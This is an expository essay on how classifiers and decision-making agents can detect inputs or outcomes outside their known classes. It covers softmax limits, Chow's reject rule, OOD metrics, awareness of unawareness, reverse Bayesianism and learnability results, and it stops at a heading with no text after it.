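# Open-Set Recognition and Novelty Detection: Can Machines Notice Possibilities They Were Never Given?

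## What it means for an input to fit no known class

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers learn from labelled examples, and the classes with training examples are the known classes. A classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs will label a photograph of an aeroplane "cat" or "dog", because those are its only options. Open-set recognition and novelty detection are overlapping fields of research on making systems detect when an input belongs to an unknown class, one that had no training examples but can turn up in use. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) mentions a food classifier to which people upload selfies, and a self-driving car that should hand control to the driver when it meets an object it never saw in training.

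The trouble starts with the way a neural network produces its answer. For each known class the network computes a number called a logit, which is higher the more strongly the network favours that class. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

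If the classifier has a third class, rabbit, the aeroplane might produce logits of 5 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for rabbit. Their exponentials are about 148.4, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 152.1, so the probabilities are about 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007. A real cat with the same logits would get the same probabilities, and so would a picture with logits of −15, −19 and −20, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Whatever the picture shows, the probabilities for cat, dog and rabbit sum to one, which leaves no probability for "none of these".

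The figure of 0.976 is best read as meaning that if this picture shows a cat, a dog or a rabbit, it is probably a cat. That may be true, but the figure doesn't measure how likely the picture is to show any of the three.

A network trained to tell cats from dogs can mistake an aeroplane for a cat because, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, training only rewards it for finding whatever separates the known classes. If pointed ears separate cats from dogs, the network may treat a pointed tail fin as strong evidence for "cat", and it has had no reason to learn the many ways in which an aeroplane resembles neither animal. Barcina-Blanco, Lobo and colleagues (2023) explain the same problem geometrically in *Managing the unknown*: an ordinary classifier divides its whole feature space (the space of measurements it computes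 from its inputs) among the known classes, so an input from an unknown class always lands in a known class's region, sometimes far from any border.

### Ambiguity, novelty and Chow's rule

A blurred photograph of a small furry animal might produce logits of 3 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for rabbit, which give probabilities of about 0.488, 0.488 and 0.024. This input is ambiguous because two known classes fit it and the classifier cannot tell which is right. The aeroplane is novel, since no known class fits it, yet the classifier's top probability for it is twice as high.

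*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces ambiguity and novelty to different causes. Ambiguity arises where classes overlap or where the model is too simple to follow the true boundary between them, and more training data of the same sort may not help in either case. Novelty arises when an input falls outside what the training data covers, because nobody collected examples of that situation, a sensor broke, conditions changed, or someone designed the input to mislead. A filter placed in front of the classifier can catch novelty just by comparing inputs with the training data, but to catch ambiguity it would need information about how the classifier handles the input.

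For ambiguity there has long been an optimal rule. C. K. Chow, an IBM researcher who had worked on machines for reading printed characters, analysed it in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), which the collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints. Let *m* be the probability of the most likely class. Suppose an error costs $W_e$, a correct answer $W_c$, and a refusal to answer $W_r$. Answering has an expected cost of $W_c + (1-m)(W_e - W_c)$, so refusing is cheaper exactly when

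$$1 - m > t, \qquad t = \frac{W_r - W_c}{W_e - W_c}$$

If a mistake costs €100, a correct answer costs nothing and a human check costs €20, then *t* is 0.2 and the classifier should answer only when its top probability is at least 0.8. The blurred animal's top probability is 0.488, so it goes to a human. Rejecting five inputs that just reach the 0.8 threshold prevents one error on average and discards four correct answers.

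The aeroplane, at 0.976, passes easily. To reject it under this rule, *t* would have to fall below 0.024, and the classifier would then reject a great many ordinary cats too. The problem is how Chow defines the probabilities. He takes the density of an input under each known class, meaning roughly how often that class produces such an input, weights it by how common the class is, and divides by the total over the known classes. If cats and dogs are equally common, a picture with density $10^{-3}$ under "cat" and $10^{-5}$ under "dog" gets a probability of 0.99 for cat. A picture with densities of $10^{-40}$ and $10^{-42}$ also gets 0.99, although in practice neither class would ever produce it. Chow also excludes from the outset any input whose total density is exactly zero, meaning that no known class could have produced it.

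This omission can make error estimates too low. Chow proved that the error rate of an optimal system follows from its rejection rates at different thresholds, so an operator can estimate errors without checking any labels. The calculation gives an input accepted at 0.976 an expected error of 0.024, but if the input is an aeroplane, the true figure is 1. When novel inputs enter the stream, the rejection rates may not reveal that the estimate is too low.

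Changing the objective does not fix the rule. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares three objectives: minimise the total loss from errors and rejections, answer as often as possible within an error limit, or make as few errors as possible while answering a set share of inputs. All three lead to the same strategy of rejecting an input when the expected loss over the finite list of labels is too high. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) distinguishes classification with a reject option from open-set recognition because a classifier with a reject option still assumes that every input belongs to a known class.

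What does an optimal rule look like once that assumption goes? Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived one. It rejects an input *x* when

$$(1 - c_{in} - c_{out})(1 - m) + c_{out}\,\frac{P_{out}(x)}{P_{in}(x)} > c_{in}$$

Here $c_{in}$ is the cost of rejecting a known input, $c_{out}$ is the cost of accepting a novel one, and $P_{in}$ and $P_{out}$ are the densities of *x* among known and novel inputs. Setting $c_{out}$ to zero gives Chow's rule. With $c_{in}$ at 0.1 and $c_{out}$ at 0.4, the ambiguity term for the aeroplane is 0.012, below the 0.1 needed to reject it on ambiguity alone, but the rule still rejects it when the density ratio exceeds about 0.22. The rule also rejects every input that no known class could produce, the region Chow deleted.

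The same work gives an example in which confidence carries no information about novelty. Suppose ten known classes are equally plausible for an input. Each gets a probability of 0.1, whether the chance that the input belongs to an unknown class is 1% or 99%. The improved rule requires knowing $P_{out}$, the distribution of novel inputs, which Narasimhan and colleagues concede hardly anyone knows.

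### Neighbouring tasks and kinds of shift

Several research communities study this problem under different names. The table uses the definitions of Yang and colleagues, who wrote their survey largely to clear up the confusion between them.

| Task | Must it tell the known classes apart? | What should it flag? | Typical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | No | Any departure from a predefined "normal" | Defective products on an assembly line |
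| Novelty detection | No | Inputs from unknown classes | Train on six of the ten handwritten digits, then show all ten |
| Open-set recognition | Yes | Inputs from unknown classes | The same digits, with accuracy on the six known ones counted as well |
| Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection | Usually | Inputs from a different source than the training data | Train on one set of photographs, then mix in pictures of house numbers from another |

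In image classification, open-set recognition and OOD detection are nearly the same task and differ mostly by convention. Open-set researchers split one dataset into known and unknown classes, while OOD researchers take the unknown examples from a second dataset. OOD methods may also train on examples from outside the known classes, which open-set researchers discourage. Anomaly and novelty detection differ partly in how researchers regard an unusual input. An anomaly is a suspected fault or fraud, while a novelty is something the system might later learn. Usage varies, though. Barcina-Blanco and colleagues reserve "anomaly detection" for finding odd items already present in the training data, which Yang and colleagues call outlier detection.

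"A different source" can mean semantic shift, which introduces unknown classes, or covariate shift, which changes how inputs look but not their correct labels, as when a cat appears in a cartoon. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes. It illustrates semantic shift with a system encountering a bicycle for the first time, and covariate shift with a system that has to work at night among familiar objects. Both shifts would occur if a system encountered its first bicycle at night.

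This distinction determines what counts as success. A good classifier should label the cartoon cat "cat", so a detector that flags it has arguably failed, even though the picture comes from a different source. Yang and colleagues accept this for most uses but make an exception for high-risk ones such as medical imaging, where it may be better for a model to reject any input that differs from its training data. A benchmark that mixes the two shifts can therefore reward a detector for flagging a new camera or drawing style when the benchmark was meant to test for new classes.

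Within semantic shift, researchers also separate near novelty, where unknown inputs closely resemble known classes, from far novelty, where they clearly do not. For the cat-and-dog classifier, a wolf is near and an aeroplane is far. Near novelty is generally harder to detect because the detector needs fine detail that the classifier may never have learned. Far novelty can also be missed, because "far" describes how inputs look to a person. Li and colleagues note that a network that has only learned to tell cars from trucks may confidently call a dog a truck.

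### Measuring a detector

A detector gives each input a novelty score, which is meant to be higher the less the input resembles what is known. It flags the input as novel when the score passes a chosen threshold. Researchers commonly use two measures of a detector's quality.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random novel input scores as more novel than a random known one, as Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) explain in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. FPR@95 is the share of novel inputs that a detector accepts as known when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known inputs. Lower is better. In the definition that *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) uses, known inputs are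 the positives, so a false positive is a novel input accepted as known. The name confuses newcomers because "false positive" suggests a false alarm.

Suppose that 20 known inputs have novelty scores of 1 through 20, one at each whole number, and that four novel inputs score 10.5, 18.5, 22 and 25. The novel inputs score higher than 10, 18, 20 and 20 of the known inputs, respectively. The novel input therefore has the higher score in 68 of the 80 possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85. To accept 95% of the known inputs, the threshold must be just above 19, so that the 19 lowest-scoring ones are accepted. Two of the four novel inputs also score below that threshold, so FPR@95 is 50%.

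If all four novel inputs instead score 17.5, each outscores 17 known inputs. That again makes 68 wins and an AUROC of 0.85, but all four fall below the threshold, so FPR@95 is 100%. A detector can therefore have a fairly high AUROC and still miss every novel input at the usual threshold. Neither measure depends on how common novel inputs are, so neither gives the share of flagged inputs that will be novel in use.

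### Three limits a system can exceed

An input can fall outside what a system knows in more than one sense, and the differences matter when one reads test results.

The narrowest limit is the list of available answers. A person given a multiple-choice question whose four options are all wrong may already be familiar with the right answer. They only need to be allowed to abstain, meaning to decline every option, and to recognize when they should.

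The training classes only loosely limit what a detector can notice. A cat-and-dog classifier is given no labelled aeroplanes, but it may still compute features that differ between aeroplanes and cats, particularly if it first learned from a broader collection of pictures. Whether a detector uses those features has to be tested.

The broadest limit is on the concepts that a system can represent. Its hypothesis space is the set of answers or world models it can consider, and the correct one may not be in that set. Hendrickx and colleagues illustrate this with a model that can only draw straight boundaries in a world where the true boundary is curved. A starker case is a label that depends on whether two yes-or-no features agree. No straight line separates the two agreeing combinations from the two disagreeing ones, so a linear classifier gets at least one of the four wrong however much data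 it is trained on. All four may be common in training, in which case a detector that looks for unfamiliar inputs would find nothing unusual, even though the classifier cannot represent the pattern that determines their labels.

Unawareness in the strict sense, which concerns this last limit, means failing to conceive of a possibility rather than thinking it unlikely. When the pieces between her opponent's king and rook move away, a chess player who thought castling unlikely can revise her estimate, but one who has never heard of castling has no estimate to revise.

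Most tests probe the first two limits. They require labelled examples of the "unknown" class, which experimenters usually get by withholding part of an existing dataset. Geng and colleagues call such classes "unknown unknown", but the experimenter knows what a handwritten seven is, and a digit classifier trained without sevens may well compute features good enough to distinguish them from other digits. Good results on these tests are evidence that a system can notice a class withheld from it, but much weaker evidence that it could notice a possibility it cannot represent. An agent might still believe that such possibilities exist without knowing what they are (awareness of unawareness), and it could hold this belief before encountering any strange input.

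## Decision theory for an agent that expects unforeseen outcomes

A patient may refuse a newly approved drug because it might have side effects that nobody has yet described. In decision theory, an agent normally lists the possible outcomes, gives each a probability and a value, and chooses the action with the highest average value. The patient is worried about outcomes that are missing from the list.

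### Why conditioning cannot reach an unconceived possibility

A standard Bayesian agent spreads a total probability of 1 over the hypotheses it considers. It conditions on new evidence by multiplying each hypothesis's probability by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescaling the results to sum to 1 again.

*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) describes a food inspector who tests five restaurant dishes for salmonella. She considers two hypotheses. If the kitchen takes the legal precautions, each dish has a 1% chance of infection, and if it is careless, the chance is 20%. All five dishes test positive. The probability of this result is $0.01^5 = 10^{-10}$ for a careful kitchen and $0.2^5 = 3.2 \times 10^{-4}$ for a careless one. If she began with even odds, she is now more than 99.9999% sure that the kitchen is careless, even though a careless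 kitchen would give five positives only about once in 3,000 visits.

Then it occurs to her that her test strips may be contaminated, which would turn every test positive. Conditioning could never have led her to this hypothesis. A hypothesis with a probability of zero stays at zero, because zero times anything is zero, and a hypothesis she has not thought of is not even on the list. Rescaling splits all the probability between the two listed hypotheses. Softmax does the same with the aeroplane, dividing a total of 1 among cat, dog and rabbit, however badly all three fit.

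The economists Karni and Vierø (2010) state in *Reverse Bayesianism* that conditioning on evidence can only shrink the set of possibilities, by ruling some out, whereas a discovery enlarges it. Columbus presumably considered shipwreck, turning back and reaching India, and no evidence about those outcomes would have moved any probability to finding a new continent.

An agent cannot, even in theory, avoid the problem by starting with every possible hypothesis, because any starting list omits some possible truths. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) cites earlier results that establish this.

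### An outcome called "none of the above"

In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2014) give the agent a way to represent what it has left out. They begin with finite lists of actions and known consequences, then add an abstract consequence *x*, which means "none of the above". It may stand for one unknown consequence, many, or none, and the agent cannot tell which.

A state of the world specifies what each action would lead to. In their example a patient chooses between two medicines for the same condition. One has been in use for years. The other is new and did better in tests, but may have long-term effects that nobody has foreseen. Each medicine can lead to success, failure or *x*, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 states. Suppose the patient gives them these probabilities:

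| State | Old medicine | New medicine | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | success | success | 0.60 |
| s2 | failure | success | 0.15 |
| s3 | success | failure | 0.10 |
| s4 | failure | failure | 0.05 |
| s5 | *x* | success | 0 |
| s6 | *x* | failure | 0 |
| s7 | success | *x* | 0.07 |
| s8 | failure | *x* | 0.03 |
| s9 | *x* | *x* | 0 |

She can fully describe the first four states. She assigns the three zeros because she is confident that the old medicine has no surprises left after so many years.

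Karni and Vierø want to infer an agent's beliefs from its choices, so they allow only bets that someone could settle. Nobody can promise to deliver an unknown outcome in s1, where none has occurred. Such a promise makes sense in s7, where the new medicine has had its unforeseen effect and everyone can see what it is. An option may therefore deliver *x* only in states that already contain *x*.

The agent's preferences must also obey seven axioms, most of them standard in expected-utility theory. The least familiar requires that the agent's ranking of payoffs in the states containing *x* should not depend on what it would receive in the others. Karni and Vierø prove that an agent satisfies these axioms exactly when it chooses as if it were maximising

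$$V(a) = \sum_{s \in D} p(s)\,u(a(s)) + \sum_{s \notin D} p(s)\,u^*(a(s))$$

Here *D* is the set of fully describable states, *p(s)* is the probability of state *s*, and *a(s)* is the consequence of action *a* in that state. The function *u* gives the utility of each known consequence, and *u\** extends *u* with one more value, *u\*(x)*, the utility of the unknown. This value is high if the agent is excited about what might turn up and low if it is afraid.

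Let success be worth 1 and failure 0. The old medicine succeeds in s1, s3 and s7, so it is worth 0.60 + 0.10 + 0.07 = 0.77. The new one succeeds in s1 and s2 and leads to *x* in s7 and s8, so it is worth 0.75 + 0.10 *u\*(x)*. The patient should take the new medicine if *u\*(x)* exceeds 0.2. If she thinks an unforeseen effect would be as bad as failure, she should stay with the old one.

Leaving out *x* changes the answer. Karni and Vierø's earlier model contains only s1 to s4. Rescaling the four probabilities to sum to 1 makes the old medicine worth 0.70/0.90, or about 0.78, and the new one 0.75/0.90, or about 0.83. Every patient with these beliefs would then choose the new medicine, however much she feared the unknown.

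An observer can detect the difference by offering the patient two bets that mention only the describable states. The first pays if the old medicine succeeds in those states (probability 0.70), and the second pays if the new one does (0.75). If she prefers the second bet but takes the old medicine, she must have something in mind beyond success and failure. For a patient who considered only the first four states, each bet would be equivalent to the corresponding medicine. The observer can also measure the probability she assigns to something unforeseen happening. If she is indifferent between winning a prize when something unforeseen happens and holding a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of the same prize, that probability is 0.10.

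Karni and Vierø object to adding "something else" to the outcomes of an ordinary decision model because the agent would then have to rank receiving "something else" for certain, an option that has no meaning until somebody knows what "something else" is. Ordinary models also fix the set of states in advance, so they cannot represent the probability of a discovery or how a discovery should change that probability.

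The theorem shows that an agent with orderly preferences acts as though it had a probability and a utility for the unknown, but it doesn't restrict their values. A patient who sets *u\*(x)* at −50 satisfies the axioms as well as one who sets it at 0.5, and neither can justify her number by what *x* contains. The number does let her weigh a small risk of surprise against a large known benefit. Karni and Vierø contrast their model with one by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, in which any action open to an unfavourable surprise ranks below every action free of surprises. Under Grant and Quiggin's model, a patient who expected only bad surprises would refuse the new medicine, however small the risk and however large the benefit.

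### What changes after a discovery

Suppose doctors now find that the new medicine can cause muscle pain. The list of known consequences grows to three, *x* now means "none of these three", and the number of states rises to 4 × 4 = 16. The first four states don't change. Each state in which only one medicine leads to *x* splits in two. For example, s7 becomes one state in which the old medicine succeeds and the new one causes muscle pain, and another in which the old medicine succeeds and the new one does something still unknown. The state s9, in which both medicines lead to *x*, splits into four.

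Karni and Vierø's rule for the new probabilities is called reverse Bayesianism. When states are added, it keeps the ratios among the probabilities of the old ones, just as ordinary conditioning keeps the ratios among the states that remain after others are removed. Here the probabilities of s1 to s4 must stay in the proportions 60 : 15 : 10 : 5, and the total probability of the pieces of s7 must stay in the ratio 7 : 3 to that of the pieces of s8. The rule doesn't determine how to divide probability between these two groups or how much to leave on the unknown.

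That remainder can shrink or grow after a discovery. Karni and Vierø observe that each new region of the Earth that explorers mapped left fewer to find, whereas discovering atoms or the structure of DNA raised questions that nobody had thought to ask. The patient may think that muscle pain was the hidden problem and little else is left, or that researchers understand the drug less well than she had assumed.

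Her choice can depend on which of these she believes. In the table, muscle pain has a utility of 0.5, and all three rows satisfy reverse Bayesianism.

| Remaining ignorance | Probability of s1–s4 | Probability of muscle pain | Probability of *x* | New medicine wins if *u\*(x)* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | −0.25 |
| Stays the same | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Grows | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.54 |

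Before the discovery, the threshold was 0.2. If her sense of ignorance shrinks, she should take the new medicine even if she considers the unknown somewhat worse than failure. If it grows, she should take it only if she is fairly optimistic about the unknown. The theory permits all three responses and gives no reason to prefer any of them.

### A catch-all among the hypotheses

The food inspector's list contains explanations instead of outcomes, so she needs something slightly different from *x*. Philosophers have long proposed a catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the specific hypotheses being considered is true. Abner Shimony suggested it in 1970 as a way for a Bayesian to keep an open mind. When someone thinks of a new hypothesis, the agent moves some probability to it from the catch-all.

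Wenmackers and Romeijn turn this into a formal procedure that, like reverse Bayesianism, preserves the ratios among the old hypotheses. Once the inspector thinks of contaminated strips, she gives that hypothesis a prior as if she had considered it from the start, and works out how well it fits the test results she already has. Under this hypothesis, five positives have a probability of 1. If the three hypotheses have equal priors, contamination is now 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen.

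But before she thought of contamination, she had no basis for deciding how probable five positives were under the catch-all, "something else", because it makes no predictions. Suppose she had given it a prior of 1%. Her confidence in a careless kitchen would have dropped to about 3% if five positives had a probability of 0.5 under the catch-all, but would have stayed above 99.99% if they had a probability of one in a million.

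Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore leave both the prior and the predictions of the catch-all as symbols without values. The symbols cancel whenever the inspector compares two named hypotheses, so she can still say that one is 3,125 times as probable as another. In the version they favour, she reasons as if the truth is on her current list, and brings the catch-all back only when a new hypothesis arrives. This leaves her without a figure for the chance that her list is incomplete. A patient choosing between medicines needs such a figure, and in Karni and Vierø's model the patient has to supply it from her own judgement.

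If the true hypothesis is on a standard Bayesian agent's list from the start, the agent's forecasts are guaranteed to converge on the true probabilities with probability 1. Sterkenburg and de Heide asked whether Wenmackers and Romeijn's agents keep this guarantee from the moment someone proposes the truth. They do if only finitely many new hypotheses follow, but the guarantee can fail if false hypotheses keep arriving for ever.

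An agent observes tosses of a fair coin and already considers the hypothesis that the coin is fair. After 20 tosses, someone proposes a rival theory on which the observed sequence was certain and the next toss has a 90% chance of heads. A fair coin had only about a one-in-a-million chance of producing that sequence. Even if the agent gives the rival theory a prior of just 0.001, it becomes about 1,000 times as probable as the fair-coin hypothesis, and the agent's forecast of heads on the next toss jumps to nearly 90%. Further tosses will discredit the rival theory, but by then someone may have tailored another to the longer record.

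The catch-all's limited probability does not prevent these errors. The agent can give each new hypothesis half the prior of the one before and never run out. The advantage of a hypothesis that fits the data perfectly doubles with every toss, so a long enough wait makes up for any reduction in its prior. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that forecasts can go wrong in this way infinitely often, even though the agent has held the true hypothesis almost from the beginning.

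Their repair changes how much credit a new hypothesis receives for old data. The agent treats the hypothesis as though it had predicted the past exactly as well as the agent itself did, regardless of how well it fits that data. The rival coin theory then starts with a probability of 0.001, which can rise only through its predictions of future tosses. Since the priors come from a limited total, new hypotheses can no longer crowd out the true one. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that this agent's forecasts of the next outcome converge on the true probabilities. They conjecture, but have not proved, that its forecasts of the more distant future do too.

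The repair rules out an inference that Wenmackers and Romeijn wanted to allow, in which their inspector sensibly concludes from the five tests she already has that her strips are contaminated. Under the repaired rule, those tests don't count as evidence for the new hypothesis, which would enter at its prior of one third. She would need two more positive tests to raise its probability above 90%. Further testing is a small burden in a restaurant but a large one where each test is expensive or dangerous. The rule protects against explanations that people invent to fit existing results, but it also delays acceptance of good explanations that those results suggested.

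Both procedures begin when somebody supplies a new hypothesis. Neither includes a rule for when the agent should look for one, although Wenmackers and Romeijn remark that the search would typically start when the evidence is very improbable under every current hypothesis.

### The dispute over reverse Bayesianism

The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that rationality does not generally require the ratios among the probabilities of old possibilities to stay the same after a discovery. In one of their counterexamples, someone sees his partner entering his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He becomes convinced that they are having an affair, and are not just on friendly terms. Another friend then suggests something he had never thought of, that the two may be planning his surprise birthday party.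 This makes an affair less probable relative to an innocent friendship, so the ratio between two old possibilities has changed, and he seems perfectly rational.

In a second case, the agent divides the old outcomes more finely without adding a new one. A filmgoer thinks tonight's foreign film is equally likely to be a thriller or a comedy. Then she realises that the difficulty of the language also matters to her. She expects easy language because she considers the cinema's owner simple-minded, and she associates easy language with thrillers. If she gives easy language a probability of 80%, and thinks that 70% of easy films but only 30% of difficult ones are thrillers, her probability for a thriller rises from 50% to 62%.

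One reply in defense of the rule is that the filmgoer was careless before, since she already knew what the owner was like. Steele and Stefánsson answer that she lacked the idea that connected the owner to the genre. Another reply is that her awareness first grew without changing any ratios, and she then quickly learned something that changed them. Steele and Stefánsson find the second step unmotivated because she received no new evidence. This reply would also make the rule impossible to break, since a defender could attribute any change in the ratios to a separate act of learning.

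Steele and Stefánsson allow that reverse Bayesianism may be defensible in the narrower settings for which its advocates designed it, including Karni and Vierø's. But it could still cause trouble there. If muscle pain were a sign that the new medicine acts strongly, discovering it would be a reason to raise the probability of success relative to failure, and keeping the proportions among s1 to s4 fixed would rule that out. Keeping the ratios is a reasonable default only when a discovery has no bearing on the old possibilities.

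This stems from a disagreement about what awareness growth is. Steele and Stefánsson hold that the agent replaces its old space of possibilities with a new one, so no clear boundary separates the beliefs that the discovery affects from those it leaves alone. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, holds that the space was complete all along and that the agent has learned to draw finer distinctions within it. Her example is a person with a wrapped book who has heard of novels and poetry but never of short stories. On the orthodox Bayesian picture she defends, the person's beliefs already covered a region for books that are neither novels nor poetry, and learning about short stories divides that region.

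This picture needs a catch-all, and critics have treated that as a fatal flaw because nobody has a principled way to assign the catch-all a probability. De Canson argues that this is not a good reason to reject the catch-all. If she is right, an agent could keep the ordinary rules of probability and conditioning, but those rules alone don't determine how probable the catch-all should be.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew also rejects reverse Bayesianism. According to de Canson, he argues that whether the rule holds depends sensitively on how one represents the growth in awareness. She notes that Joe Roussos makes the same argument but still defends the rule.

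Rationality may constrain an agent's response to a new possibility more loosely than its response to new evidence. If so, two agents could start with the same beliefs, make the same discovery, and reasonably end up with very different beliefs. An agent's designer would then have to choose part of how it responds to a discovery, because no theorem would determine that part.

### A chance of surprise for each action

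Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, study an agent that acts repeatedly and learns from the results. The agent has beliefs about which causal model is true, meaning which variables influence which others. In one of their examples, a colonial governor in India offers a bounty for dead cobras. His causal model includes snakes, hunters and the bounty, but not the possibility that people will breed cobras to collect the money. He expects a payoff of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, but the breeders' snakes escape and he gets −5.

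Unlike the governor, the tribe in another example never finds out that its belief is false. It performs a ritual every morning because it believes the sun would not rise otherwise, and every sunrise is consistent with that belief. Halpern and colleagues call this a steady state, in which the best action according to the agent's beliefs produces only observations that leave those beliefs unchanged.

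Neither the governor nor the tribe allows for the possibility that their model is incomplete. To represent an agent that does, Halpern and colleagues add a believed chance of surprise for each action, ξ(*a*), and a guess *v\** at how much it would be worth to learn something unforeseeable. The value of an action becomes

$$V^*(a) = \xi(a)\,v^* + (1 - \xi(a))\,\big[\text{payoff now} + \delta \times \text{value of continuing}\big]$$

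where the quantities in brackets are the agent's expectations under its current models, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to the next period. The medicine example fits this form. With δ at zero, the old medicine has no chance of surprise and is worth 0.77. The new one has a 0.10 chance of surprise and is otherwise worth 0.75/0.90, which gives 0.75 + 0.10 *v\** again.

Suppose the governor looks only one period ahead, thinks that doing nothing carries no risk of surprise, and guesses that a surprise would be worth −5. The bounty is then worth −1 − 4ξ, and he should drop it if he puts the chance of surprise, ξ, above 25%. He could reach that conclusion without thinking of cobra breeders, just by noticing that the scheme pays strangers to respond in ways he cannot foresee.

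The same formula can make an experiment worthwhile for the tribe. The ritual is worth 9 a day, so performing it for ever is worth 90 when δ is 0.9. They believe that skipping it once would bring nothing that day and 81 from resuming the next. If they value a surprise at 100, they should skip the ritual only if they put the chance of surprise above about 47%. A tribe that put the chance lower would keep performing the ritual and never discover its mistake. Halpern and colleagues note that the prospect of novelty attracts an agent mainly when it expects little from its familiar options.

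Unlike a novelty detector, an agent of this kind can be cautious about an action before any strange input arrives. But it still needs a way to set each ξ(*a*). Halpern and colleagues include a function that revises these values after every observation but leave its form open. A novelty flag might feed into it as evidence, or the agent might fix its response to flags in advance, as an updateless agent would. The model also uses one value *v\** for every surprise, although a surprise from a bounty on cobras and one from a missed prayer could differ enormously in value. An agent that starts with ξ at zero for every action and has no rule for raising it will choose exactly as the governor did.

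## Proofs about when novelty can be detected

An agent could take a novelty flag as a sign that a surprise has become more likely, but only if the detector works on inputs that nobody had when it was built. Researchers have tried to prove that some detectors do. Known data alone are enough to limit false alarms. A guarantee against missed novelties also requires either an assumption about the novel inputs or a sample that contains some of them.

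### Open space risk

Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave the problem its first mathematical form. Since an ordinary classifier gives every part of its feature space to some known class, they singled out open space, the part far from any training example. They defined a classifier's open space risk for one class as

$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}$$

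where *f(x)* is 1 if the classifier accepts *x* as a member of the class and 0 if it doesn't, *O* is the open space, and $S_o$ is a large ball that contains the open space and all the training examples of the class. The ratio is the share of the accepted region that lies far from the data. Training should then minimise a weighted sum of this risk and the errors on the training examples.

*Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2014) defines a point as "far" from the training data, and so in open space, if it is more than a distance *r* from every training example. Suppose a single feature describes each picture, the training dogs are spread densely over the interval from 0 to 1, *r* is 0.5, and $S_o$ runs from −10 to 10. A classifier that accepts everything above −1 accepts an interval of length 11. The 2 units between −0.5 and 1.5 are near the data and the other 9 are open space,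 so its open space risk is 9/11, or about 0.82. The risk falls to 1/3 if the classifier accepts only inputs between −1 and 2, and to zero if it accepts only inputs between −0.5 and 1.5.

Bendale and Boult proved that a designer can always reach zero in this way if the classifier's score for a class falls with distance from the known examples. A high enough threshold on the score then limits the accepted region to inputs near those examples. OpenMax, a replacement for softmax, has the same kind of bound. A threshold on softmax gives no such bound, because the top probability can approach 1 as an input moves away from every class. When Bendale and Boult tried a softmax threshold on photographs from 100 unknown classes, the classifier did about as badly as one that never rejected anything.

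Zero open space risk does not guarantee that a classifier will reject novel inputs. In the example, doubling *r* to 1 would have given the classifier that accepts −1 to 2 a risk of zero without changing any of its decisions. The risk is calculated from volume, regardless of where novel inputs fall. A wolf with dog-like features lies inside the accepted region, and so does an aeroplane if the network computes cat-like features for it. Scheirer and colleagues justified using volume by a principle of indifference, which treats every label as equally likely where there is no evidence, and they called their formula only one of several possibilities. Geng and colleagues describe it as qualitative. Bendale and Boult warn that a classifier with zero risk may have little or no ability to recognise new examples of the known classes.

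### What it would mean to learn detection from known data

A stronger guarantee would concern the errors themselves. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extending their conference paper of 2022, asked when an algorithm that sees only known examples can be sure of approaching the best possible detector. They consider a set of possible worlds, each consisting of a distribution of known inputs and a distribution of novel ones. The algorithm may know the set but not which world it is in. Detection is learnable for that set if some algorithm *A*, given a sample *S* of *n* known examples, satisfies

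$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_D(A(S))\big] - \inf_{h \in H} R_D(h) \le \epsilon(n)$$

in every world *D*. Here $R_D$ is the average cost of errors, *H* is the set of rules the algorithm can choose from, and $\epsilon(n)$ is a bound that shrinks to zero as *n* grows. The left side is the excess risk, the amount by which the algorithm falls short of the best available rule. Ordinary classification meets this standard for any distribution whatever, as long as *H* is not too flexible.

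An example with two worlds shows why detection is different. In both worlds, known inputs are uniform on [0, 1], but novel inputs are uniform on [0.5, 1] in world A and on [2, 3] in world B. Training data contain only known inputs, so they have the same distribution in both worlds. Suppose that rejecting a known input and accepting a novel one count equally as errors. Any sensible rule accepts [0, 0.5] and rejects everything outside [0, 1], so the only remaining choice is the share *q* of [0.5, 1] to accept.

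| World | Known inputs rejected | Novel inputs accepted | Risk | Best possible risk | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5(1 − *q*) | *q* | 0.25 + 0.25*q* | 0.25 | 0.25*q* |
| B | 0.5(1 − *q*) | 0 | 0.25(1 − *q*) | 0 | 0.25(1 − *q*) |

The two excesses add up to 0.25, so at least one of them is 0.125 or more. More training examples would not lower this bound, because the algorithm already has the exact known distribution and has no information about the other one.

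### The impossibility theorems

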